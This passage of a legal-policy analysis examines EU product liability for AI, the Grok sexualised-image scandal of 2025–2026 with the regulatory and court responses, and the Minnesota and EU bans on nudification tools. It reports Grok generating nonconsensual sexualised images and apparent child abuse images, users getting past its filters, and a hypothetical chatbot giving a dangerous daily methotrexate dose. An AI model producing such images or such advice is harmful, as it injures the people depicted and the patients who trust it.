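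*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a similar chatbot, built by a Southeast Asian firm on an American open-source model, and concludes that the model developer's legal responsibility is unsettled. The directive settles part of this question for Europe. The developer is a possible defendant, and if it supplied the model outside any commercial activity, the patient can still hold the app firm liable for the model's flaws.

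### The development-risk defence

The directive holds makers liable even when they are not at fault, with one large exception. A maker is not liable if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" when the product went on the market, or while it was within the maker's control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This exception largely decides who pays when a model does something that nobody foresaw.

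The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The preamble refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, and "not to the actual knowledge of the economic operator in question". A small start-up therefore has to meet the same standard as a large laboratory. In 1997, the Court of Justice interpreted the same words in the 1985 directive in *Commission v United Kingdom*. It held that industry custom is no excuse either, but that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. Its adviser, the Advocate General, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to know.

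Accessibility is harder to judge for AI, because developers do much of the most advanced research themselves and do not publish all of it. A developer that found a flaw in its model and kept quiet could argue that the knowledge was not accessible to anybody else. This argument should fail, since a company that has discovered a defect can hardly prove that nobody could have discovered it. A rival that had the same flaw in its own model, and no access to the research, would have a much better argument.

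The defence also weakens with time if the maker keeps control of the product. A car maker once didn't have to worry about research published after the car left the factory. A company that hosts a chatbot has to keep up with research for as long as it runs the chatbot, because a flaw that was undiscoverable in January may be described in a paper by May. Read literally, the text might require the maker to show that the flaw remained undiscoverable after the injury, which would make the defence nearly useless, because the injury often reveals the flaw. Courts will more likely look at what people could have known up to the day of the injury.

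The most difficult question is when an AI flaw counts as undiscoverable. In one sense, almost any chatbot behaviour can be discovered, since somebody only has to type the right words. But nobody can try every possible conversation, and a maker will say that "could be discovered" must mean by some known method, not by luck.

In the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from donated blood. The authorities knew that some donations carried the infection but at first had no test to show which. The judge refused them the defence because they knew about the risk, even though they could not identify the infected bags. The decision does not bind courts in the EU, but its reasoning fits language models well. The industry knows that models sometimes invent facts, though nobody can say in advance which answers will be false. On this reasoning, a made-up dose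 is a known risk, and the defence covers only kinds of failure that nobody had thought of.

Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the flaw, as it does with foreseeable misuse. If the court describes it as "language models make mistakes", that covers nearly every failure, and the defence would almost never apply. The defence could apply under a narrower description, such as "this model gives the wrong dose when the conversation has mentioned gardening", because nobody knew about that flaw. The legislators' statement that the maker of a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable supports the broad description. But it is in the preamble, which can guide a court's reading of the defence but cannot remove it.

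The usual argument for the defence is that a company cannot guard against a flaw nobody could have discovered, so making it pay does not make the product safer and may discourage useful inventions. This argument is weaker for AI than for most products, because the developer decides how long to look for flaws before release and how widely to release the model. The developer can also spread the cost of rare injuries over millions of customers, which an injured patient cannot do.

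### The same app with a flaw nobody could detect

Now suppose the model recommends the right dose of methotrexate in every test anyone has devised. It wrongly recommends a daily dose only after a particular sequence of unrelated topics, which no method known at the time could have uncovered. The patient follows the advice and is hospitalized.

She can still sue the same companies for the same injury, and the app is still defective, because defectiveness depends on the safety the public may expect, not on what the companies could have known. The outcome can change only if the companies prove the development-risk defence. If the court follows the reasoning of the blood case, that defence fails, because wrong answers about medicines are a known risk of language models.

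If the court accepts their narrower description of the flaw, she gets nothing under the directive. She could still sue for negligence under German law, but we have assumed nobody was careless. Her health insurance would pay her hospital bills, and she would bear much of the remaining loss herself.

The next patient is in a better position, because once the first case is public, the flaw is part of the state of knowledge, and the companies still control the software. In a country that allows the defence, the losses from an unforeseen capability therefore fall mainly on the people it injures before anyone understands it.

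A patient in Finland would have won the first case, because Finland excludes the defence altogether. The directive lets member states keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reports that Hungary limits the defence for medicines and that Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products. Under the 1985 directive, Luxembourg also excluded it completely, Spain excluded it for food and medicines, and France excluded it for products made from the human body. A complete list under the new directive won't be available until member states have notified the Commission.

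States may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of product if the exclusions are proportionate and serve a public interest. A government could try to exclude AI systems this way, but it would have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion. Reed Smith's survey mentions no such plan.

### Losses outside the directive

Several harms that AI can easily cause do not count as damage under the directive. One is pure economic loss, such as when an AI agent misunderstands an instruction and sells a customer's investments at a bad price, but causes no injury or property damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection against injury with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear an agent's losses. Discrimination, such as an unfair refusal of credit, does not trigger liability by itself either.

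Humiliation alone does not count as damage under the directive. If a colleague posts a fake nude of a woman, her psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised and certified, affects her general state of health and could require treatment, according to the preamble. If it does count, she can also claim for pain and suffering where national law allows this. Otherwise she has to rely on privacy law, criminal law or a claim that somebody was at fault.

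The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting a model in a public repository does not normally count as commercial supply, but giving it away in the course of business does. Supplying software in exchange for personal data is also commercial, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The exemption therefore covers a hobbyist who shares a model, but probably not a large company that gives its model away to attract customers.

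The European Commission proposed a second law to help with claims of this kind, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022, together with the new product rules. Claimants would still have had to show fault under national law, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The proposal would have made claims for humiliation or lost money easier to prove where national law already allowed them, but it would not have created a new right to compensation.

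The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). Officially, it withdrew the proposal because it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and the member states. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The two explanations are compatible, since a Commission that wants fewer rules has little reason to keep pushing for a stalled proposal.

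The argument has since revived. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. That is a weak answer on compensation, because the AI Act doesn't give injured people a right to it.

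A maker is not liable under the product directive if it proves that it did not put the product on the market or into service. The directive may therefore not cover damage that a model does during testing before release, even if the victim is someone unconnected to the maker. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who should be responsible for harm at that stage.

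### Twenty-seven national laws

The directive takes effect through national legislation, and most governments have been slow to pass it. Less than four months before the 9 December deadline, a Reed Smith survey found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other member states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

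Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October, and by 4 December the government had not introduced a bill, according to Januschewsky. He advises software makers to act as if the new law already applied, because the directive leaves Austria little room to change it.

National laws will also differ. Member states may not make the rules stricter or looser except where the directive allows it, but the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption. Reed Smith expects courts may have to decide whether this wording is lawful.

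For injured people, a late national law is a more immediate problem than a slightly different one. A directive binds governments, and a private person generally cannot enforce it directly against a company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to sue the state for the delay. Unless Austria's parliament makes its new law retroactive, an Austrian injured by a chatbot released on 10 December may have to argue that software is a product under a 1988 act.

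## Grok's sexualised images, winter 2025 to 2026

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began telling its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok edited the pictures and posted the results as public replies. It is a general-purpose chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Regulators invoked laws against illegal content. Victims sued under both statutes that name the harm and product-liability law, so the episode allows a direct comparison of the two approaches.

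### From "spicy" answers to public undressing

xAI advertised Grok as permissive from the start. At the launch in November 2023 it promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in *Doe v. xAI*, which a South Carolina woman brought in January 2026, gives the later dates. From about August 2024, paying users of X could tag Grok in a post and have it create or edit an image. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode that, as an employee boasted, could "do nudity". On 24 December 2025 the company opened the tagging feature to all users of X, free of charge.

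Musk then announced that users could edit any image on X with one click, and use of the feature rose sharply on 29 December. On 2 January the South Carolina woman posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed. The next day she found that Grok had posted a version of it in a revealing bikini. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that more than a hundred people saw the picture in the three days it stayed up. The woman says X refused to remove it.

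The first responses from X and Grok differed. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot writes that account's replies, so the post is weak evidence of the company's view. X's Safety account held users responsible, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

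On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited the image feature to paying subscribers. Other users who asked for an edit received a link to the subscription page. The complaint cites researchers' estimate that Grok was still producing 1,500 such deepfakes an hour on 9 January.

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes a worldwide block on edits and a separate block on newly generated images that applied only where such images are illegal. The South Carolina plaintiff says the change did nothing to stop deepfakes in the United States. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the standalone Grok app was still undressing people in pictures.

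### Counting the pictures

The best-known figures come from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok's image feature produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool identified photorealistic sexualised images, and the researchers reviewed by hand those that seemed to show children. They found 12,995 sexualised images (65% of the sample), including 101 that appeared to show children (0.5%). If the same shares held for all the images, Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

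The sample is large enough to estimate the first figure well. The second is based on only 101 images, so from sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

The definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling error. The Center counted photorealistic people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing as sexualised, as well as people in sexual poses. Its researchers did not see the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not tell whether the person had consented or whether the original was already sexualised. The 3 million images therefore include an unknown number that harmed nobody. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the 23,000 images of children as CSAM, which goes further than the Center did, since some pictures of children in swimwear may not be illegal.

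Other counts support the general scale. For The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. In what it called a conservative estimate, the newspaper found that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Three teams using different samples and definitions put the share between 41% and 65%.

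Removal was also slow. According to Holyrood, 29 of the 101 images of children in the Center's sample were still up on 15 January.

### Did anyone fail to foresee it?

xAI can hardly call this capability unforeseen, because it built and advertised a mode for nudity. When a reporter tried the mode in August 2025, it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift, although the reporter had not asked for nudity. In its published system prompt, the instructions that Grok receives with every request, xAI wrote that Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless another policy applied. A separate safety prompt prohibited CSAM but, according to the complaint, did not mention deepfakes of adults.

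"Nudify" apps, which digitally undress people in photos, had existed for years before Grok's images, and by January 2026 the British regulator had fined one such site for poor age checks. Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act eight months earlier. In June 2023 NBC News found pornographic deepfakes of popular TikTok users on X, some of them weeks old. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post on the network that asked readers whether they had "ever wanted to see your neighbor" without clothes. He adds that X blocked his organisation's research into the problem.

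Only the scale of the harm might have surprised anyone. Earlier tools required a user to find an app, upload a picture and then share the result, whereas X combined these steps in one reply under the victim's own post. But a company that adds an image editor to a huge social network should expect many people to use it, so any surprise does little to excuse the company. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

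The case therefore tests how quickly each kind of rule works against a general-purpose product when the danger is already well known, but it is a poor test of how rules handle capabilities nobody knew about.

### Regulators

The main responses, in order of date, were these:

| Opened in 2026 | By whom | Legal basis | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act | Open, no provisional finding |
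| 14 January | California's attorney general | State law | No reported outcome |
| Mid-January | Ashley St. Clair, in New York | Mainly product liability and nuisance | No reported ruling on the claims |
| 23 January | *Doe v. xAI*, in California | Product liability, privacy and others | Procedural rulings only |
| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Open, no decision |
| 16 March | *Doe 1 v. xAI*, in California | CSAM statutes, product liability and others | No reported ruling on the claims |
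| November | Virginia and Oregon | State lawsuits | Newly filed |

Britain's regulator was the first in the table to act. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on Monday 5 January, gave it until Friday to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation the following Monday. The Online Safety Act combines the two approaches by naming the illegal content, including CSAM and intimate images shared without consent, and imposing duties that resemble a conformity rule. A platform must assess the risk that users will meet such content, update the assessment before any significant change to the service, and take proportionate measures. Ofcom can therefore ask whether X reassessed the risk before it gave everyone an image editor, without proving that anyone at X knew about a particular picture. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

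The investigation has still been slow. Ofcom called it "a matter of the highest priority" in January. By mid-October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had dropped the duties to protect children from the case for now and had not yet reached the provisional decision required before a final one.

The act also leaves a gap for some chatbots. According to the law firm Katten, it treats AI images that users share on a platform like any other user content, but it does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search multiple websites and cannot generate pornography. Whether the act covers Grok therefore depends partly on where people use it and partly on what it can do. Ofcom considered xAI's position separately from X's.

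The European Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the systemic risks of their services and report on them every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published reports mentioned Grok. She argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. One report rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". X could omit the riskiest part of its product and face no immediate consequence. The Code of Practice's open-ended search for risks has the same weakness. The EU's AI Act was not a faster alternative, because the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

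In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into whether the images broke state law. According to Hendrix, 35 state attorneys general, later 37, wrote to xAI demanding action. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon did not sue until November (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). Their suits allege that the company built the "spicy" mode to produce nudity (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*).

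The federal harm-category rule, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, was less useful than its supporters expected. María Elvira Salazar, one of its sponsors, said Grok's sexualised images were "exactly the abuse" it was written to stop. But the Act defines an intimate image as one showing nudity, sexual conduct or sexual fluids, and many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis. The South Carolina woman's picture probably fell outside this definition. The duty to remove images within 48 hours had not yet taken effect, so X did not have to meet that deadline even for pictures that qualified. British law has a different definition, which includes bodies covered only by underwear or visible through transparent clothing.

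Indonesia and Malaysia had the fastest effect by temporarily blocking access to Grok on the weekend of 10 January. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* also records a formal notice from India's government and a criminal investigation in France. A block requires no finding about design or intent, but it also cuts off lawful users.

### What the victims' lawyers argue

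The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in *Doe 1 v. xAI*, brought by three young women and girls from Tennessee, shows most clearly how the two approaches differ in court. It contains thirteen counts based on the same facts.

Five of the counts rest on named harms. Three allege that xAI produced, distributed and possessed CSAM, and are brought under Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain child sexual abuse crimes sue for damages. The production count relies on a ban on altered, or "morphed", images of identifiable children, which the Supreme Court left in place in 2002. The fourth count alleges that xAI profited from sex trafficking, and the fifth that it violated California's right of publicity, which forbids the commercial use of a person's likeness without consent.

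Two counts allege design defects, one under strict liability and one under negligence. The other six include public nuisance, unfair competition, emotional distress and negligence per se. Negligence per se connects harm-category rules to product-liability rules because it treats the breach of a statute as proof of carelessness.

The named-harm counts have a large advantage in damages, because a plaintiff who wins under Masha's Law can choose a fixed sum of $150,000 instead of having to put a dollar value on her suffering. But the underlying crimes require the defendant to act knowingly, and xAI can say that it did not know what a particular user was making. The plaintiffs answer that xAI knew Grok could produce such material and released it anyway. Courts will have to decide whether knowing about a capability is enough. If it is, almost any developer of an image model would be at risk.

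The design counts avoid that problem, because a plaintiff need not show that xAI knew about any picture. Both complaints are detailed about the safer designs available, and they list safeguards that they call standard in the industry:

- removing sexual and abusive images from the training data
- hiring outsiders to attack the model before release
- rejecting dangerous prompts
- checking each finished picture before the user sees it

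Rival products already use such measures, which makes it hard for xAI to argue that an alternative design was impractical. The Tennessee complaint also alleges that a model able to make sexual images of adults cannot be prevented from making them of children. If so, the only safe design would block all adult nudity, which would burden lawful use much more. The claim looks too strong, since a filter can catch many pictures of children, though it will miss some where the person's age is unclear.

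The design counts are weaker on injury. American product liability traditionally compensates bodily harm and damaged property. The South Carolina plaintiff alleges shock, embarrassment and fear for her job, which fit more easily into claims for invasion of privacy or defamation. Her complaint includes both among its eleven counts. The CSAM statutes do not apply because she is an adult. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit AI images sue under federal law.

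St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, brought the case that relies most on product-based claims. She says that Grok made sexual images of her, including one from a childhood photograph, and argues that the chatbot is unreasonably dangerous as designed and a public nuisance.

The Tennessee complaint also alleges that xAI licensed its technology to other companies, often abroad, whose apps let customers make CSAM with Grok. Ofcom's case against X and the Commission's proceedings would not directly cover those apps. A product claim against the model's developer might, if the plaintiffs can prove the model itself was defective.

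### The company's defences

xAI's main public position is that the user is responsible. In July 2026 the company put it into practice by suing a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to generate CSAM, the first case of its kind, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) pointed out the irony in the title.

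X's position is sound in criminal law, since the person who asks for the picture intends the harm. It helps xAI much less in a product case, because a user's wrongdoing generally excuses the maker only if the maker could not have foreseen it. X's comparison with uploading is also inexact, because an uploader already has the picture, whereas Grok creates it.

Musk has also disputed the facts, denying that he knew of "any naked underage images" produced by Grok. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports his denial alongside an abuse survivor's allegation that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. His denial does not contradict the Center's count of sexualised pictures, most of which need not have shown nudity.

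An online service would normally raise Section 230 as its first defence, but the statute does not protect anyone who helped to create or develop the content, even in part. xAI could argue that Grok was only a tool because the user chose the photograph and wrote the instruction. The counterargument is strong in California, where the Ninth Circuit held in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) that a site loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Grok added the unlawful part to a lawful photograph of a clothed woman. Section 230 would better protect X as the host of pictures that users made elsewhere. The statute also has an exception for some trafficking claims, which may explain why the Tennessee complaint includes one.

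No reported ruling in these cases has addressed Section 230, the design counts or the CSAM counts, because the parties are still arguing about where the cases should be tried. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes *Doe v. xAI* in the summer of 2026, when it had four plaintiffs. xAI asked Judge Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas, where X's terms of service require users to sue, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. It says that the three plaintiffs who use X clicked "Got it" on notices of the new terms. Their lawyers reply that xAI has produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens and that one plaintiff opened his account in 2009, under terms that did not bind him to later changes. The fourth plaintiff is not alleged to use X, so the clause is harder to apply to her. Pitts has let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms over xAI's objection.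 xAI also sued St. Clair in Texas, claiming that she breached its terms by bringing her case in New York.

### What changed the product first

The restriction to paying users came on Ofcom's deadline or the day before, and the block on edits came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Every private suit came later, so liability for damages did not directly cause either change, though xAI's lawyers presumably expected the suits.

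The dates do not prove that Ofcom caused the changes, because in the same ten days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India sent its notice, politicians on both sides of the Atlantic protested, and newspapers ran the story daily. The Center attributes the first restriction to "widespread condemnation". The safest conclusion is that public pressure, backed by the threat of official action, produced the changes within about two weeks, long before any authority had established a breach. Officials could make that threat quickly because the content was plainly objectionable and already illegal in many countries, which is an advantage of rules that name a harm.

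Ofcom can clearly claim credit for one change. While examining X, it found that some accounts without age verification could still open pornography behind the age gate. X fixed the fault after Ofcom raised it, though the fault had little to do with Grok's images.

The changes to Grok itself were not very effective. In June 2026, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still carried explicit deepfakes. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that the chatbot was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026). By then, legislators in Minnesota and the European Union had written new bans on the tools themselves, and xAI was challenging Minnesota's ban in court.

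## Two bans on sexual deepfake tools: Minnesota and the European Union

While the victims' lawyers were still arguing with xAI about where to hold a trial, Minnesota and the European Union each banned the tools. Both laws address the same harm, realistic sexual images of identifiable people, and put the duty on whoever supplies the software. A supplier breaks Minnesota's law if its software makes such an image, but the supplier of a general-purpose tool breaks the European Union's law only if it should have expected such images and did too little to prevent them.

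### Minnesota bans the outcome

The Minnesota law grew out of a case that predates the Grok scandal. In June 2024 Jessica Guistolise learned that a man she had trusted for over 20 years had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and made pornographic images and videos of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. She and two of the others testified before a House committee in February 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Some victims thought existing laws on intimate images were inadequate because they deal with sharing a picture, according to FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*. For Molly Kelley, another of the three witnesses, the harm began when the man made the picture.

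The Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology*, usually called HF 1606, bans sexual deepfake tools. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let users "nudify" an image or video with it, or do so on their behalf. To nudify is to alter or generate an image or video so that it shows an intimate part that the original does not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the identifiable person shown. The act also forbids advertising such services. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1, the governor signed it on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August.

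The only exemption is for software that requires the user's own "technical skill", meaning substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill to control the result. This protects the makers of ordinary photo-editing programs, which people with enough patience have always been able to use to fake nudes.

The company's knowledge and intentions don't matter, and neither good filters nor the subject's consent is a defence. If a professional model uploads a clothed photograph of herself and asks for a nude, the company that supplies it breaks the law. The legislators took their definition of an intimate part from the state's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh. Read literally, the ban covers an app that replaces a man's long trousers with running shorts in a photograph, though a judge would probably look for a way to avoid that reading.

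A company might base a safeguards defence on the word "allow", arguing that it doesn't allow what it has spent money trying to stop. That could help the maker of a downloadable program. It does much less for a company that runs the model on its own servers, because the company's system makes the picture, which comes close to nudifying an image on the user's behalf.

Under the final act, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. News reports usually give the amount as $500,000 per violation, which was the minimum in an early version of the bill, according to a summary by the Minnesota House Research Department. The penalties fund grants to organisations that help victims of crime.

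The person depicted can also sue for punitive damages, legal fees and up to three times her actual damages. The act expressly counts mental anguish as damage, so her claim avoids the main weakness of the design-defect claims against xAI. Texas and California had already passed laws against operators of nudification services, but MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes Minnesota's as the first outright state ban on the technology.

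### *X.AI v. Ellison*

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the act took effect. It did not dispute the harm, and it conceded that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping the spread of fake nudes of real people. Its claim was that the act violates the First Amendment because it is overbroad.

Normally a plaintiff can complain only about violations of her own rights. In free-speech cases, though, a court can strike down a whole statute if it has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones. A company challenging the statute can therefore rely on pictures that other people would have made.

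At the August hearing, xAI's lawyers used parody as their example. They said the legislators should have copied the definitions in Minnesota's older deepfake law and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, and should have made exceptions for protected speech. Because the act covers only realistic images, it would allow a crude cartoon of a naked politician but not a lifelike picture of a president as the emperor with no clothes. Other examples based on the act's wording include the consenting model, the man in running shorts, and a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction.

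Because xAI is challenging the statute, it has to show that the lawful pictures are substantial compared with the material the state may restrict. That material includes much of the child abuse images, obscenity and fake nudes that users make to humiliate someone. The comparison is difficult for xAI, and nobody has counted the lawful pictures.

xAI also argued that the act restricts speech by its content. Courts uphold such a law only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that few laws pass. The attorney general's lawyers replied that the act regulates what a tool can do. They cited decisions that treated computer code for printing guns, and devices for breaking copyright locks, as functional rather than expressive. They also cited Judge Conway's ruling that Character.AI's app is a product. On their view the state need only show that the act serves a substantial interest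 without burdening much more speech than necessary.

The comparison with a lock pick is not very convincing, because Grok's function is to make pictures, and only what a picture shows separates a lawful edit from an unlawful one. The state's lawyers had a better point about xAI's standing to speak for its users. The company was defending the freedom to make pictures that it does not permit, since its own rules forbid nudifying real people and it has sued a user for getting round its filters.

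This suggests that xAI's real objection is to liability without fault, meaning penalties for pictures that get past filters it says are rigorous. The First Amendment is indirectly involved, because a company that cannot be sure of its filters may withdraw the whole feature, including its lawful uses. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The state's lawyers cited this willingness to adjust the tool as evidence that the act would place little burden on xAI.

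The US Justice Department, which prosecutes people under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, sided with xAI. Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the federal government's view of a case to which it is not a party. The statement compared Minnesota's law with federal laws on the same kind of harm. Klasfeld's *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (2026) reports that the department argued the law went much further than Congress had and could stifle AI. The Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, two free-speech groups with no stake in xAI, also thought some of the law's wording went too far.

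#### What the judge decided

On 31 July and again on 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the act. The second request was for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the act while the case continued. Before granting one, federal judges in Minnesota weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning, the irreparable harm it faces without the order, the harm to the other side, and the public interest.

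Frank did not rule on xAI's chance of winning. His main reason for refusing was delay. The company had sued nearly three months after the governor signed the act, and Frank thought a company that really feared irreparable harm would have moved faster. The state's lawyers had pointed out that the challengers of another Minnesota law with the same starting date, a ban on prediction markets, all sued before the governor signed it or within about a week afterward.

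Frank found that the balance of the remaining factors tipped "steeply in favor of the State", according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He came close to the constitutional question when he described the ban on tools as a direct response to the state's conclusion that acting against users after the images circulate "is not enough". But he called the constitutional issues complex and put them off, keeping the act in force without deciding whether it is valid.

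#### The appeal

xAI appealed the same day. Frank also refused to suspend the act during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported on 9 September. On 2 October the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit did suspend it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order is one sentence long and gives no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

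In February the same court let Minnesota keep enforcing its ban on election deepfakes because the plaintiff had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI's delay was much shorter, at three months, and it sued before the act took effect. The judges may have thought the delay unimportant, or they may doubt that the act is constitutional. Courts normally consider the plaintiff's chance of winning before granting such an order, so the order is a bad sign for the state, but it does not decide whether the act is constitutional.

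No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December, when the act had been in force for about nine weeks. During that time Ellison said the state was enforcing it. When FOX 9 tried the tools, Grok refused its request, but some other apps still made explicit images.

### How the ban got into the AI Act

The European ban became law as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone its high-risk rules. The Commission's draft had no ban on sexual deepfake tools, but after the Grok scandal, the Council and Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026. The bill had to pass before August, when the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied, so the ban moved quickly too.

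Parliament's version banned "nudifier" systems but exempted those with effective safety measures. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires safeguards that are "reasonable and adequate". The word "effective" would have encouraged regulators to judge safeguards by their results, and every picture that got through would have counted against the company. The final wording focuses on what the company did and could have done.

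The regulation adds two practices to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The first concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The second concerns CSAM, with an exception for anyone who has a lawful reason under national law, and the preamble mentions testers who check whether a system complies. Developers in the European Union should therefore have less of the testing problem that Britain had to solve with a separate defence.

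### The test for providers

One of the two ways a provider can break the ban is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. This covers ordinary nudify apps, including any sold as a fashion tool if its advertisements promise to undress people, because the AI Act counts advertising as evidence of intended purpose. A company may still sell a system for making sexual images of consenting adults, but according to Recital 12, the paragraph of the preamble that explains the ban, it should distribute the system in a way that lets it collect and prove consent.

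The other way is the one that matters for general-purpose tools, and it has several parts. The forbidden material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or the functions it offers users. Since January 2026, no maker of an image editor can plausibly say it never expected users to ask for nudes. A button for "spicy" pictures would make foreseeability even easier to prove.

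The regulation doesn't define "reproducible", but the natural reading is that someone else can get the same kind of result by doing the same thing. Image models involve some chance, and a prompt that works one time in five would be enough, while a single picture that nobody can obtain again would not. A regulator can check whether a prompt works by running it. That is much easier than the inquiry in a lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide, where a court has to reconstruct one person's state of mind.

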